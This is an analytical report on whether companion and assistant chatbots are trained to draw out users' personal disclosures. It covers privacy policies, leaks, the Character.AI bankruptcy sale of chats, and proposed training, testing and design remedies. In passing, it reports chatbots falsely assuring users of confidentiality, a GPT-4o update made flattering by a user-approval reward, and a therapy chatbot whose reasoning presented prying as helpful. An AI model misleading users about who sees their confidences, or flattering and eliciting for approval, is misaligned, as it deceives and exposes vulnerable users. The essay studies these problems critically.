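A companion robot for an older person passes some of what it hears to a carer, as the service's terms allow. People who use companion apps mostly expect nobody to read their conversations, but the companies keep them. Privacy policies, a regulator's fine, two leaks and a bankruptcy show fairly clearly what companies can do with those conversations. It is hard to tell from this evidence whether a company trained its chatbot to draw out personal disclosures.

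### What the policies allow

Caltrider, Rykov and MacDonald reviewed 11 romantic chatbots for the Mozilla Foundation in *Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* (2024). Ten of the 11 companies had policies that either reserved the right to share or sell personal data for purposes such as advertising, or were too vague to rule it out. About half did not promise every user the right to delete their data. The reviewers also looked for trackers, pieces of code that report what a user does, often to another company. They detected 24,354 in the first minute of using Romantic AI and 955 in the first minute of using Eva AI, the next highest count.

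The first figure includes companies with vague policies, even if they have never sold any data. The tracker counts are far too high to be counts of separate recipients. The review is also nearly three years old.

Eva AI elicited disclosure more directly, urging users to share their secrets and desires and asking for photos and voice recordings. A designer could have written those requests, so they need not have come from training.

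The companies behind general assistants give themselves similar freedom. King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). All six appeared to train models on users' chats by default. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. The policies often omitted information the researchers needed, so even a careful reader can't always tell what a company does.

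Anthropic had only just joined the other five in training on consumers' chats, which it did not normally do until August 2025. It then asked users to choose, with the training option already switched on, and began keeping chats for five years instead of 30 days for anyone who left it on. A diagnosis that somebody typed to get help with a letter could be stored for that long.

"Training on chats" can mean having a model imitate the better replies, searching the chats for failures, or using people's reactions to build a reward model. Disclosures are useful to the company in all three cases because they make the data more like real life, but only a reward model could reward the chatbot for seeking them. The policies rarely distinguish between these uses.

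People read some of the chats too. In 2025, Google told Gemini users that human reviewers saw some conversations and that it kept the reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history. It advised users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. In August 2025, contractors who assessed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that they often saw users' names, phone numbers and selfies. Contractors are unlikely to know a user's friends, but these details can show them who made a confession.

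### Advertising

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services. It gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups and advertisements for boots. People could opt out only by not using the AI. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

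Meta also promised not to choose advertisements based on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership. If that exclusion works, the most intimate conversations earn Meta nothing directly from advertisers, and a chatbot rewarded for advertising revenue would do better to ask about someone's holiday plans than about their childhood. This is a reason to doubt that advertising alone pushes a chatbot to draw out people's deepest secrets.

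But the exclusion is hard to apply. If a new father mentions that he hasn't slept for a week, he has told Meta about both his health, which it promised not to use, and his need for a better cot, which the promise doesn't cover.

### A fine and two leaks

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the American company that makes Replika, €5 million in April 2025. In February 2023, it had ordered Luka to stop using Italians' data. It found that, at that time, Luka had not identified a legal basis for the ways it used people's data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka also had no way to check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors.

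The Garante fined Luka for failing to justify and explain what it did with data, not for prying. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, including what data the company used and whether it anonymised them. That investigation is closer to the question of whether training rewards drawing out disclosure, although it still concerns the training data more than what the model learned to do.

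Conversations can also leak without anyone at the company deciding to use them. In 2024 a hacker stole data from Muah.ai, a site for making sexual and romantic companions. The data included about 1.9 million email addresses and the prompts people had written to describe the companions they wanted. Some addresses contained real names, which linked those people to the fantasies they had described.

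In 2025 the security news site Cybernews found that the maker of two other companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who knew where to find it. The server held 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users. The data contained no names but did contain IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match against older leaks to identify users.

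Raters can't foresee leaks like these when they score a reply. The leaks do not show how many users suffered for them afterwards.

### Character.AI runs out of money

The Character.AI bankruptcy has produced the best public record of what happens to companion chats when a company fails. Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) reports that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides or other harm to users' mental health, and that the lawsuits hastened its decline.

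The company filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep running while it sells its assets under a judge's supervision. The sale is meant to raise as much money as possible for creditors. Users who have confided in a chatbot want something else from the sale, and public officials had to raise that concern on their behalf.

In late October the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on what personal data the company could sell and on what terms. According to the office's filing, the company had 12 million monthly active users, who typically used its chatbots for two hours a day. The office had also noticed, Smalley reports, that when users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot replied that it was "a safe, confidential space to share openly".

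When two American consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the quotation from a notice that 39 states and the District of Columbia filed two days after the bankruptcy began.

Zhan's team had to instruct a chatbot to promise confidentiality, but Character.AI may never have instructed its chatbots to do so. A model playing a therapist will tend to write what therapists say, and therapists promise confidentiality because law and professional rules require them to keep it. Either way, the promise misleads the user about who will have access to the conversation, much as in Gratch and Lucas's experiment with a hidden operator.

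The company's written policy was less reassuring and harder to follow. In it, the company told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but reserved the right to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The office wanted the company to produce the earlier versions and show how it had told users about the changes. The earlier versions matter because someone who confided in a chatbot in 2024 did so under the policy in force at the time.

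### The first bid

Disney made an opening offer of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The offer did not include the app or the chats, which remained for sale with everything else, and the states wanted conditions on that sale.

The 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions in October for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data, but had little success at first. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge, Brendan Shannon, indicated that he would overrule objections to the rules for the auction. The standard contract for bidders that the company filed on 5 November included none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The contract also barred a buyer from treating a state investigation as a serious problem with what it was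 buying. Any protection for the chats would have to come from the judge's order.

On 14 November the company named its first bidder for the rest of the business, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which somebody had set up in Delaware the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of the company's liabilities. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, goes through the list of what the money would buy:

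- the website and apps
- all the AI models
- users' account information and chats
- advertising and analytics data
- the brand and nine patents
- the accounts through which the company earned money from other firms' advertisements.

The data included records of users' consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks, which a buyer would need in order to respect users' choices. But Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the proposed agreement neither required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor restricted how it could use the information or pass it on. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal also depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again, and that the promises about their privacy would end when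 the sale closed.

The company asked to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal its investment strategy. On 24 November, Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on condition that the company name the backer (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. For about ten days, people who had told a chatbot about their eating disorders could not have found out who was offering to buy those conversations.

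### What the states objected to

By then 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, had filed a fuller objection. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the sale included more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors. The chats included conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters labelled "therapist" and "physician", and sexual conversations with adults and children. Each chat came with the user's profile, IP address and possibly other location data.

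The sale also included risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. A company has good reason to make such scores, because it can hardly help someone in danger without first noticing them. But the scores also form a list of vulnerable people. Users never typed the scores, so they could not have kept them out of the sale by being careful about what they disclosed. This is the gap in contextual integrity concerning inferred information, and it puts safety and privacy in direct conflict.

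The attorneys general argued that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data, sell the data on, or hand them to a new owner without telling anyone. A few weeks earlier, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, had told Smalley that the new owner would inherit the old policy. She said it could change the policy only with users' consent, which some might give in return for an incentive. The states' reading is safer for this sale because they based it on the actual contract, which the company had not yet published when Saubestre spoke.

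The Consumer Federation of America, one of the groups that had tested the therapist chatbot, also wrote to the judge to warn that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). This is a prediction about what a buyer might do, and nobody has produced evidence that Smirks and Pangs intends it.

The officials did get a privacy ombudsman. The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November, and Oregon's attorney general announced the same day that he had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of chat data, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*. An ombudsman can advise the judge but can't block a sale. Thomson had less than two weeks before the auction on 1 December.

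### The winning bid

Smirks and Pangs beat at least one rival bidder in the auction. Character.ai valued the winning bid at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2 December 2026). Judge Shannon still has to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, so the court has not yet decided what happens to the chats. Character.ai expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

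The company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the new owner would keep the app running and that the chats would be transferred so people could keep using their accounts and characters. It also announced that under-18 users' accounts and associated data would not go to the buyer.

The first point deserves more sympathy than the attorneys general gave it. Some companion users interviewed by Chiu and Foote worried more about losing their conversations than about the company keeping them. If the court removed every chat, a person who had talked to the same character for two years would find that it could no longer draw on those conversations.

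But that argument covers only people who still use the app. Excluding minors leaves about 19 million American accounts. Character.AI had 12 million monthly active users worldwide, so even if all of them were American adults, about 7 million accounts would have been inactive that month. The true number is probably higher because many users live elsewhere, though a few people may hold several accounts. The new owner doesn't need the inactive users' chats to run the service for everyone else. It could ask them first, or hold the chats back until they return.

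By excluding minors, the company conceded one of the states' main demands. The exclusion works only if the company knows who is a minor, and children often give a false age. The states also asked the court to protect chats that people wrote when they were minors, which would cover someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and is now 19. The company's announcement refers to "accounts of under-18 users", and it is unclear whether that includes that person's account.

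Excluding a chat from the sale also doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. Jones writes that the company acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. Models can sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. Because the models are part of the sale, Jones wants the court to pause it until the court knows how the company built them. The states asked that the sale exclude both sensitive data and models trained on it. The company's announcement gives no sign that it agreed to the states' request.

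### What the price shows

The $32 million price covers the brand, the apps, the models and the patents, as well as 21 million people's chats. It comes to about $1.70 for each of the roughly 19 million adult American accounts, but the chats might account for most of that or almost none of it.

The $1.70 figure is not an upper limit either. The buyer is also taking on some of the company's liabilities, a lot of attention from regulators, and a business that was losing about $32 million every four months. A buyer might value the chats at far more than $32 million and still offer only that much for the whole package.

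As a rough comparison, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for its licence and some legal claims, and planned to hire most of the staff, without getting any chats. A good part of Character.AI's value therefore lay outside its users' conversations. Smirks and Pangs can't have been bidding mainly for the minors' accounts, because it raised its cash offer from $10 million to $24.7 million even though the final terms leave those accounts out.

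In another bankruptcy, Google offered the defunct airline Spirit $10 million for employees' personal data to train models, Smalley reports. This gives a clearer price for personal data because the offer didn't include a business, and it shows that a technology company will pay for a large store of such data alone. It doesn't show what confidences are worth, because a model would learn very different things from an airline's staff records than from a two-hour conversation about a divorce.

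### Whether anyone trained for it

A company can profit from what users disclose without having rewarded its model for seeking disclosure. Showing that a company trained its chatbot to draw people out would require evidence about the training, such as the instructions given to raters or the definition of the reward.

Kentucky comes closest to alleging this. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI in January, accusing the app of encouraging suicide, isolation and psychological manipulation. The complaint also describes the product as technology that "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", as quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. Kentucky alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

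Together, these allegations describe a loop in which the chatbot draws out disclosures that are then used to improve it. Character.AI confirms in its own documentation that it trained on conversations. The claim that the chatbot draws out disclosures remains an allegation, and "induces" could describe a chatbot that is just pleasant to talk to. To prove it, Kentucky would have to show what the company scored its models on.

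When Andreessen Horowitz announced its investment in Character.AI in 2023, it predicted success for companies that improve their products by "connecting user engagement back into their underlying model". This is good evidence of what the investor hoped for but weaker evidence of what Character.AI's engineers did, and engagement is not the same as personal disclosure.

Companies' statements about their own training are more useful. In May 2025, OpenAI said that the flattering GPT-4o update it had withdrawn included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. So a leading company has trained on real users' approval, as Williams and Carroll's team did in simulation. Neither OpenAI nor the makers of Chai, who filtered replies for engagement, reported rewarding personal disclosure or measuring whether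 it rose.

The internal document most relevant to drawing out disclosure comes from Meta. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for contractors helping to train Meta's customisable chatbots to message users first. A chatbot could follow up within 14 days if the user had sent it at least five messages. It was supposed to draw on what the user had said before, and to stop if the user didn't answer. The stated purpose was to bring users back and keep them.

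A message that recalls an earlier conversation and asks how things are going invites disclosure, so Meta was deliberately training a form of elicitation. Its aim was to retain users, not to draw out secrets by rewarding empathy. In one reported example, a chatbot about films asked whether the user had found any new soundtracks. The same training could produce "Did you ever hear back about the biopsy?", which many people would find kind and which would keep them talking just as well.

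The US Federal Trade Commission may already have some of the missing documents. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots, how they test for harm, and how they use or share what people tell the chatbots. The orders began a study, which is separate from any enforcement case. The commission ordered social media and video companies to hand over similar information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

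Character.AI's records could answer part of the question sooner. According to the states' filings that Jones cites, the company told its proposed buyer that it had tracked the source of each model's training data and which consents applied. Those records would show whether a conversation with a pretend therapist went into a model. Determining whether the company also rewarded the model for getting people to have that conversation would require seeing how the company scored the model's replies.

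## Remedies in training, testing and model rules

A developer who decides how to score a chatbot's replies can also make prying expensive. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

*R*′ = *R* − *λN*

*R* is the ordinary empathy reward, *N* is the number of unneeded personal items the chatbot drew out, and *λ* is the penalty for each one. Raters in effect set *λ* to zero. Neither RLVER nor the curiosity reward included such a penalty. The closest research penalises models for passing on private information. Its methods could help build this penalty, but it provides no evidence that the penalty would stop a chatbot from prying.

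### What price to charge

In the earlier invented example, a personal question raised the expected score over two turns by 0.03, and 70% of users answered it. If none of those answers was needed, asking the question lowers the expected score overall when *λ* is above about 0.043 (0.03 ÷ 0.7).

The privacy penalty, *λ*, also applies to questions that a good listener ought to ask. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot that they can't see the point of anything any more. Five are thinking about suicide and would say so if asked. Asking raises the score by 1 for each of them, because the chatbot can then help them get to safety. Of the other 95, 57 answer with something personal, such as a divorce, that the judge counts as unneeded. Asking everyone therefore adds 0.05 to the average score and subtracts 0.57*λ*, so it raises the score only if *λ* is below about 0.088. At 0.10, the value used in the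 earlier example, the model would learn not to ask about suicide.

If only two of the 100 were suicidal, and 59 of the others gave unneeded answers, the limit would fall to about 0.034. No single penalty could then deter the prying question without also deterring the question about suicide.

Improving the labels would help more than adjusting the penalty. The 57 answers look unneeded only in hindsight. A pharmacist may ask every customer who wants a certain painkiller what else they take. Most answers make no difference, but one could reveal a dangerous interaction. If the judge labels answers by whether they turned out to be useful, the penalty falls most heavily on questions meant to catch rare dangers. The judge could instead assess whether a competent person, knowing only what the chatbot knew at the time, would have asked. The question about suicide would then carry no penalty, whatever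 people answered. This standard works well in medicine but is loose in emotional conversations, where a competent listener might ask almost anything.

### Who decides what was needed

Developers could ask users which facts a chatbot needs, but users often don't know, especially in health. Clinicians could settle many medical cases in advance by listing what a chatbot should ask about a given drug or symptom. Most other conversations have no such list, and hiring people to label them would expose the disclosures to even more people. Developers would therefore probably use another language model to judge which facts are needed.

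*Contextual Candour* (2026), which trains models to reveal different amounts to people in different roles, shows how such a judge can work. The judge checks a reply against a list of sensitive facts and reports whether each one is disclosed, its confidence, and the type of leak. *Need to Know* (2026) comes closer to separating needed from unneeded information. It trains a model to rewrite a user's query before another model answers it, keeping the essential details and leaving out the private ones. Its reward checks for both matching words and similar meaning, because a model could get round a single check by paraphrasing. A chatbot could similarly get round a count of question marks by writing "I'd love to hear about your family."

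Both methods depend on knowing the sensitive facts beforehand, which is easy with simulated users because the developer can write those facts. With real users, the judge has to work out from the conversation alone what is personal and what the request required.

The judge must also distinguish disclosures the chatbot drew out from those the user volunteered. Penalising volunteered facts would teach the model to discourage people from talking. With a simulated user, the developer could replay the conversation several times from the same point, sometimes with the chatbot's actual reply and sometimes with a neutral one, and penalise only the extra disclosures that follow the actual reply. This would also detect sympathetic replies that draw people out without asking a question, but it would multiply the computation needed for training.

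### How the penalty should grow

*Privacy-R1* (2025) gives a model a reward of 1 for completing a task well and 0 otherwise, then subtracts a penalty that rises with the square of the leakage. If an empathy reward penalized unneeded items in the same way, three items would bring nine times the penalty of one. This suits identifying details, because a town, a job and an illness reveal much more together than separately.

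*Contextual Candour* takes nearly the opposite approach. It penalizes the most severe leaks in full and reduces the penalty for any others, which keeps the reward on a stable scale. In a companion chatbot, further prying would then add little to the penalty once the user had revealed several serious things.

*PrivAct* (2026) argues against adding help and privacy into a single reward, because a large gain in helpfulness can then outweigh a small leak. It gives a positive reward only when nothing leaks. This is reasonable for a model that controls every word it passes on, but a chatbot doesn't control what a user says in reply. Someone invited to talk about a bad week will nearly always mention something the chatbot doesn't need, so a chatbot trained this way would probably stop inviting people to talk.

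### Training for contextual integrity

Researchers have had some success in training models to respect contextual integrity. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training that combines explicit reasoning about the context with a reward for appropriate disclosure, using only about 700 synthetic examples. On PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark, the training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while preserving the model's usefulness.

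This training concerns which private information a model passes on. For example, an assistant that has read about a man's illness in his email must decide whether to mention it to a colleague. *Contextual Candour*, *Need to Know*, *PrivAct* and *Privacy-R1* also start with private facts that are already in the system. A model could score perfectly on PrivacyLens and still ask strangers for personal details, such as how their marriages are going.

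Adapting the method to questions looks feasible, since 700 examples is a small number. Deciding what the examples should teach is harder. People broadly agree on what a colleague should know about someone's illness, but they have had much less time to agree on what a chatbot company should know, and the company receives any answer to a personal question its chatbot asks.

The training would also have to avoid rewarding silence. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains assistants that act through software tools, has a judge compare two responses and mark down both leaks and omissions. The judge's instructions include the warning that "withholding useful safe details can be a harmful omission". If a user asked for a painkiller, a similar judge of chatbots' questions could mark down both a response that recommends one without asking about other medicines and a response that asks about the user's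 marriage. But if one response leaks and the other leaves out something essential, *PrivacyAlign* scores them as a tie. Ties contribute little to training, so the judge gives the least guidance in these cases, which are the hardest.

### Rewarding the parts of empathy separately

A single empathy score can't show whether a user felt comforted, got useful help, or enjoyed confiding. It may also reward follow-up questions, which Cao and colleagues' interviewees took as a sign of understanding.

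A developer could instead have raters score each reply for validation using only what the user had said so far, then score help at the end of the conversation. Scoring validation this way would remove the incentive to draw out a sad story in order to sympathise with it later. Asking about medication would still raise the help score when the answer improved the advice.

In Kirk's trial, people's sense of being understood rose much more than their comfort in sharing, which gives some reason to think that the two can change separately. However, none of the training experiments described earlier tested a reward that scores them separately, and raters may not keep the scores distinct. Someone who enjoyed a conversation might rate every part of it highly.

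The split would also undervalue venting. If talking helps a lonely man but leads to no advice, the benefit appears in neither score. A developer could also score his mood at the end of the conversation, but that would bring back the original incentive.

Rewarding only validation may not stop a model from asking questions either, because training for warmth can change other behaviors, as it did in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. The developer would still have to check whether the model asks them.

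### A test before release

A useful test would compare three versions of a chatbot: the original, one with empathy training and, as a control, one with an equal amount of training in a neutral style.

Each simulated user would have a request and a list of private facts. The woman from the first example might have stopped taking her medication, separated from her husband and fallen behind on the rent. In half the conversations, she wants help wording an email to her manager, and in the other half, she wants to know why she feels dizzy. Nothing else about her changes, so the chatbot needs to know about the medication only when she asks about the dizziness. A chatbot that never asks personal questions would do well with the email but badly with the dizziness.

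The developer should also fix how easily she discloses. For example, she might reveal a fact 85% of the time when the chatbot asks for it, 40% when it invites her to say more, and 10% when it only sympathises. The 85% is close to the rate at which people answered two of the chatbots in the trial by Zhan's team. The other two figures are guesses and would have to be replaced with results from experiments on people.

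For every fact she reveals, the test would record whether it was needed and whether she volunteered it or the chatbot invited or requested it. In some conversations she would say that she'd rather not discuss her husband, and the test would count how often the chatbot returned to him. Invented results might look like this:

| Version of the chatbot | Needed facts revealed | Unneeded facts revealed per conversation |
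|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.8 |
| After neutral training | 62% | 0.9 |
| After empathy training | 75% | 2.1 |

Compared with neutral training, empathy training increased the share of needed facts by 13 percentage points and added 1.2 unneeded facts per conversation. The developer would have to decide whether the better help justified the extra exposure. If most of the unneeded facts followed direct requests, the developer might be able to train the model not to make them and keep much of the benefit.

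The test should cover the whole product, including its written instructions, its memory and any filter that chooses between replies, like the one on the Chai app.

Simulated users may disclose too much. In a study by Ebead and colleagues, simulated actors gave private information to people with no right to it. The researchers varied the situation, the language model that played the actors, and the disposition and decision-making style of the actor who held the information. A release test could vary the same things to check whether a chatbot pries mostly when users are trusting.

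Real people also lie, lose patience and leave, which simulated users rarely do unless instructed to. A test without these reactions could make blunt questioning look more productive than it is. Since simulators vary widely in how much they reveal, a developer should use at least two and rely mainly on differences that appear with both. Neither should be the model that supplied the reward in training, because the chatbot may just have learned what scores well with that model. A smaller trial with people who know what they are testing and can withdraw would then show whether the differences also appear with real users.

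### What the developers' written rules cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules for how their models should behave. Such rules give raters and testers a standard to apply and help outsiders tell a fault from an intended behaviour.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out the rules for its models, commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). This provision most directly addresses the commercial incentive to keep people talking. But it describes what OpenAI intends, and a chatbot can learn to pry without anyone intending it. It is also debatable whether an hour spent telling ChatGPT about a divorce is "non-beneficial" if the user feels better afterwards.

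OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also committed the company to protecting people's privacy when they use AI and to not letting its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the current version, from 29 October 2026, keeps those commitments unchanged. An earlier update in August clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

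The October version has a new section on context, which covers memories, earlier conversations and files. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes its main rules. A model should not use information "merely because it is available", and should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. It must not claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. The section also requires contextual integrity. For example, if a woman tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

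These rules address what a model does with personal information once it has it. The same section encourages the model to ask, or to state its assumption, when something is unclear or sensitive. That is sensible in one of the Spec's examples, where an agent is about to pay a bill and the bank details have changed, but it doesn't help a model decide whether to ask an exhausted user if she might be pregnant.

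Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example fits that criticism, since hardly anyone would defend announcing the woman's pregnancy to her colleagues. He also regrets that the Spec no longer has a separate section telling the model to be curious. Removing that section might slightly help privacy, because a model trained to show curiosity about people may question them more.

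Another new passage is a better starting point for a rule about elicitation. It criticises models that optimise "for immediate approval" and notes that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. People can regret a confession in the same way. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, and a model might apply the principle to confessions without a specific rule. Testers would find it much harder to check whether a model does this than whether it follows a written limit on personal questions.

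Anthropic's rules address engagement more directly. Askell and Carlsmith say in *Claude's constitution* that Claude should not optimise for engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping the person find other sources of support. The constitution also tells Claude not to help businesses collect their users' data illegally. But a trusted person often asks about a marriage or a medical result, so the trusted-person standard discourages exploiting what people confide more clearly than it discourages asking them to confide.

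Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI models is still a draft. The 37-page code focuses on human control and is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Visible reasoning could help an investigator find a model whose reasoning shows an intent to pry. It would help less if the reasoning presented the behavior as good for the user, as it did with the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues.

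None of these provisions covers when a model should not ask a personal question. A direct rule might require a model to ask for personal information only if the answer could change the help it gives, to explain why it is asking if the reason isn't obvious, and not to return to a subject the user has declined to discuss. The rule would need an exception for people who want to talk, and companion chatbots would rely on it constantly.

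Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says the document directly shapes Claude's training but that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. In March OpenAI released tests that use a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. If the Spec had a rule about personal questions, those tests could include it.

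The rule's rank would matter as much as its wording. The Spec lets developers who build products on OpenAI's models override its defaults, but not its "root"- or "system"-level rules. Mowshowitz reports that the description of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private personal information, which is different from drawing it out. If the rule against drawing it out were only a default, a companion app could override it with a single instruction to ask users about their private lives.

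## Remedies in product design and law

Companion apps may be able to override a developer's rule against prying, so users need some protection that doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. Product designers can provide part of it, and legislators have begun to provide more. Most of these measures protect information after the user has typed it. The main product measures that change how a chatbot gets the information are restricting its memory and limiting its questions.

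### Warnings and redaction

The last chance to warn users about disclosing personal information is just before they send a message. For *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a panel that appears when a user tries to send a name, email address, phone number, postal address, social security number or date of birth. The user can replace each item with a label, a vaguer version or a fake, or send the message unchanged. The panel also has buttons for turning off memory and for opting out of training, an option many ChatGPT users don't know they have.

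The woman who told a chatbot that she had stopped taking her medication would have seen no warning, because her message contained none of those six things. Software can recognise a phone number by its form, but it has to work out what the user's request required to recognise an unneeded disclosure.

The researchers analysed what only ten computer science students said and wrote, and did not measure an effect. Every student used the ordinary chatbot in the first session and the panel in the second, so any change between sessions could be partly due to practice.

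A tool that checks messages on a company's server receives the personal details it is meant to protect. *Rescriber* (2024) describes a browser extension that avoids this by running a small language model on the user's device. Before a message is sent, the extension replaces a name such as "Alex" with a placeholder or with "my colleague". Both tested versions helped people cut excessive disclosure in every prompt.

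*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reports a randomised trial of similar suggestions. A chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, with instructions to "elicit a concrete personal story". Afterwards, some people could edit their transcript freely, some could also accept an AI's suggestions for removing or blurring identifying details, and the rest could change nothing. The AI's suggestions cut identifying details by 41.2%. Among those who could only edit freely, identifying details rose by 2.6%, because some people added to their answers.

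That increase is weak evidence that control makes people careless, since the free editors changed only 24 messages in total. The small number of edits matters more, because these editors felt about as much in control of their privacy as the people who had the AI's help, even though their transcripts still identified them just as well.

The 41.2% is a fairer measure of the tool than a comparison of the final transcripts, which contained 57% fewer identifying details per message with the AI's help (0.107) than with no editing (0.247). The figures imply that the tool's users had revealed only about 0.18 per message to begin with, so part of that gap existed before any editing. The tool also helped less when people had revealed more. The quarter of users who had revealed the most removed 36% of their identifying details, compared with 62% for the quarter who had revealed the least.

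The researchers then asked everyone in both editing groups to share their unedited transcripts too, and guaranteed confidentiality. All of them agreed, so people who had just deleted an employer's name now handed it over. This shows that redaction protects people only until someone they trust asks for the original. The researchers did not try asking without the guarantee, so the trial can't show whether the promise persuaded anyone.

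None of these tools reduces elicitation. Li's interviewer had the same instructions to draw out personal stories regardless of which editing tools people would get at the end. Even with the names removed, a story may still identify the person who told it.

### Deletion and private processing

Temporary chats and automatic deletion shorten the time a company holds a disclosure. Suppose someone reveals one sensitive thing a day. A thief who copies the database would find roughly 1,800 disclosures if the company keeps chats for five years, 30 if it keeps them for a month, and two if it deletes them after 48 hours. The person still reveals just as much in each case, and deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

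The name of such a feature can also lead users to expect more privacy than it provides. OpenAI has said it may keep copies of ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons. The reassurance might still affect people. In the trial by Cox's team, a chatbot that promised to forget made people more comfortable discussing loneliness at a first meeting, though they did not write significantly more.

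Private processing goes further and stops the operator from reading the chat. The user's device checks cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. It then encrypts the message so that only that software can open it, in a part of the server that the operator's staff can't inspect. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works roughly like this.

Private processing prevents an operator from reading chats, and therefore from selling them or training on them, so it removes the commercial value of personal disclosures more thoroughly than a privacy policy could. But it doesn't change a model that has already learned to draw out personal details, and it makes such a model harder to detect because researchers can't study the chat logs. The operator could also still collect thumbs-up ratings, which don't reveal the conversation, and use them to choose between versions of the model. If people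 like the version that asks about their marriages, the operator will choose that version even though nobody at the company has read the chats.

### Memory, warmth and questions

Users of the chatbot CareCall gave more details about their health when it remembered earlier calls, though memory may not have been the only reason. A chatbot without memory can't follow up on a biopsy the user mentioned in an earlier conversation, so switching memory off by default should reduce how much the chatbot draws out of users as well as how much of their information could be exposed.

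The drawback of turning memory off is that users would have to restate anything relevant each time, because the simulated ChatGPT that Hadi Nezhad and colleagues built then considered only the latest message. Someone who has to explain her diagnosis in every conversation discloses it more often than someone who explains it once.

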